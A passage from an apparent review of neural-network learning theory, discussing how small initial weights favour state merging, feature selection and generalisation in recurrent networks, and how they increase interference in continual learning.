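The researchers explain the merging by a local argument. Suppose two strings should always lead to the same outputs, whatever digits follow. Nearby hidden states produce similar outputs, so moving one state towards the other can be the fastest way to reduce the error. In their simplified model, the two states merge completely if, roughly,

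C < N · G^(n − m),

where C is a constant that depends on the architecture and N is the number of continuations of the two strings in the training data. The length of the shorter string is m, and n is the length of the shortest continuation, which here is zero. G is below 1 and stands for the initial scale. It is the factor by which the untrained network shrinks the distance between two hidden states at each step. For strings of eight digits, G^(−8) is 2.3 if G is 0.9 and 256 if G is 0.5, so smaller initial weights make merging much easier.

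To test the prediction, van Rossem and Saxe varied both the initial scale and the amount of training data. All the networks fitted their training data, but accuracy on strings of 100 digits jumped from chance to 100% once the initial weights were small enough and there was enough training data. No comparable experiment exists for the routing task. Merging gives strings with the same meaning the same internal state, as the shared code does for inputs in different notations.

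The researchers obtained similar results on other tasks that a machine with a few states can solve. But in a transformer trained on modular subtraction, they found merging only in the attention patterns, not in the hidden layer, so the explanation may not apply to transformers.

The continuous exclusive-or task requires no memory. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* describes networks that receive two angles, each as a cosine and a sine, and must determine whether exactly one lies in the upper half of its circle. The answer depends only on the sines, and the rich networks learned to ignore the cosines.

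Suppose that training leaves out every input whose two angles both lie between 90° and 180°. An input with angles of 120° and 150° is then new, but its sines are the same as those of a training input with angles of 60° and 30°. A network that uses only the sines therefore gives both inputs the same code and the same answer. The two raw inputs have cosines of opposite sign and a dot product of exactly zero, so nothing makes a lazy network give them the same answer.

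The rich networks therefore had to learn which input features mattered, and large initial weights prevented this. However, the researchers did not hold out a whole pairing of halves. The training data included other examples with both angles in the upper half, for instance. The result supports the claim that small initial weights help a network find the right parts, but it does not show that the network can combine them in a new way.

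### Learning one rule after another

Small initial weights can be a disadvantage when a network learns its rules one at a time. Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?*, trained recurrent networks to place plants on a circular dial. Each plant has one position in summer and another in winter, and the rule is the angle between them, which is the same for every plant in a task. The networks learned task A, then task B with new plants, and then returned to task A. Task B's rule was the same as task A's, slightly different or very different.

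The researchers multiplied all the initial weights by a factor γ (unrelated to the initialisation rate of the arithmetic transformers), which ranged from 2 in the lazy regime down to 0.001 in the rich regime. They compared a single recurrent network with a modular one, which sent the plants from each task to a separate group of recurrent units and so, in effect, was given a switch between tasks.

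With large initial weights, the two networks behaved much alike. As γ fell, the hidden states of both networks occupied far fewer directions, and the single network forgot more of task A. At the smallest scales, the single network's accuracy on returning to task A dropped most when the two rules were very different. Its winter answers also shifted towards the rule of task B, especially when the rules differed only slightly. The modular network showed little of this interference at any scale.

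This probably happened because the single network stored the rule in directions that all the plants shared, so changing the rule for the new plants also changed it for the old ones. The sharing that lets a network apply a familiar rule to new cases also lets later training change that rule. Sandbrink and colleagues' networks also overwrote earlier tasks when nothing constrained their learned switches.

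The modular network avoided the problem because the researchers gave it the task for each plant. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) describes a way to infer this information instead. It treats each task as a sequence of stages drawn from a common set, in an order that depends on the task. The context is then the current stage, and inferring it could guide which skills a recurrent network uses.

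Korte and colleagues measured forgetting and transfer between tasks, not accuracy on unseen combinations of rules. They also warn against treating γ as a pure control of the regime or of dimensionality, because it may also change how easily the network trains. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, a June 2026 follow-up, describes dimensionality as the variable that determines when modules help, but it too changed dimensionality by changing the initial weights.

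In a recurrent network, the initial scale also determines how long the untrained network retains information about its input. In PyTorch, the software that Korte and colleagues used, the default recurrent weights shrink a typical pattern of activity to about 58% of its size at each step. With γ = 2 the pattern would grow by about 15% per step until the units reached their limits, and with γ = 0.001 it would vanish almost at once.

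The same problem could affect the C-PRO results, because the networks there have to retain the rules and the first stimulus until the second one arrives. Large recurrent weights might hurt generalisation by making the hidden state unstable as well as by keeping training lazy. Scaling only the input and output weights would help to separate the two explanations.
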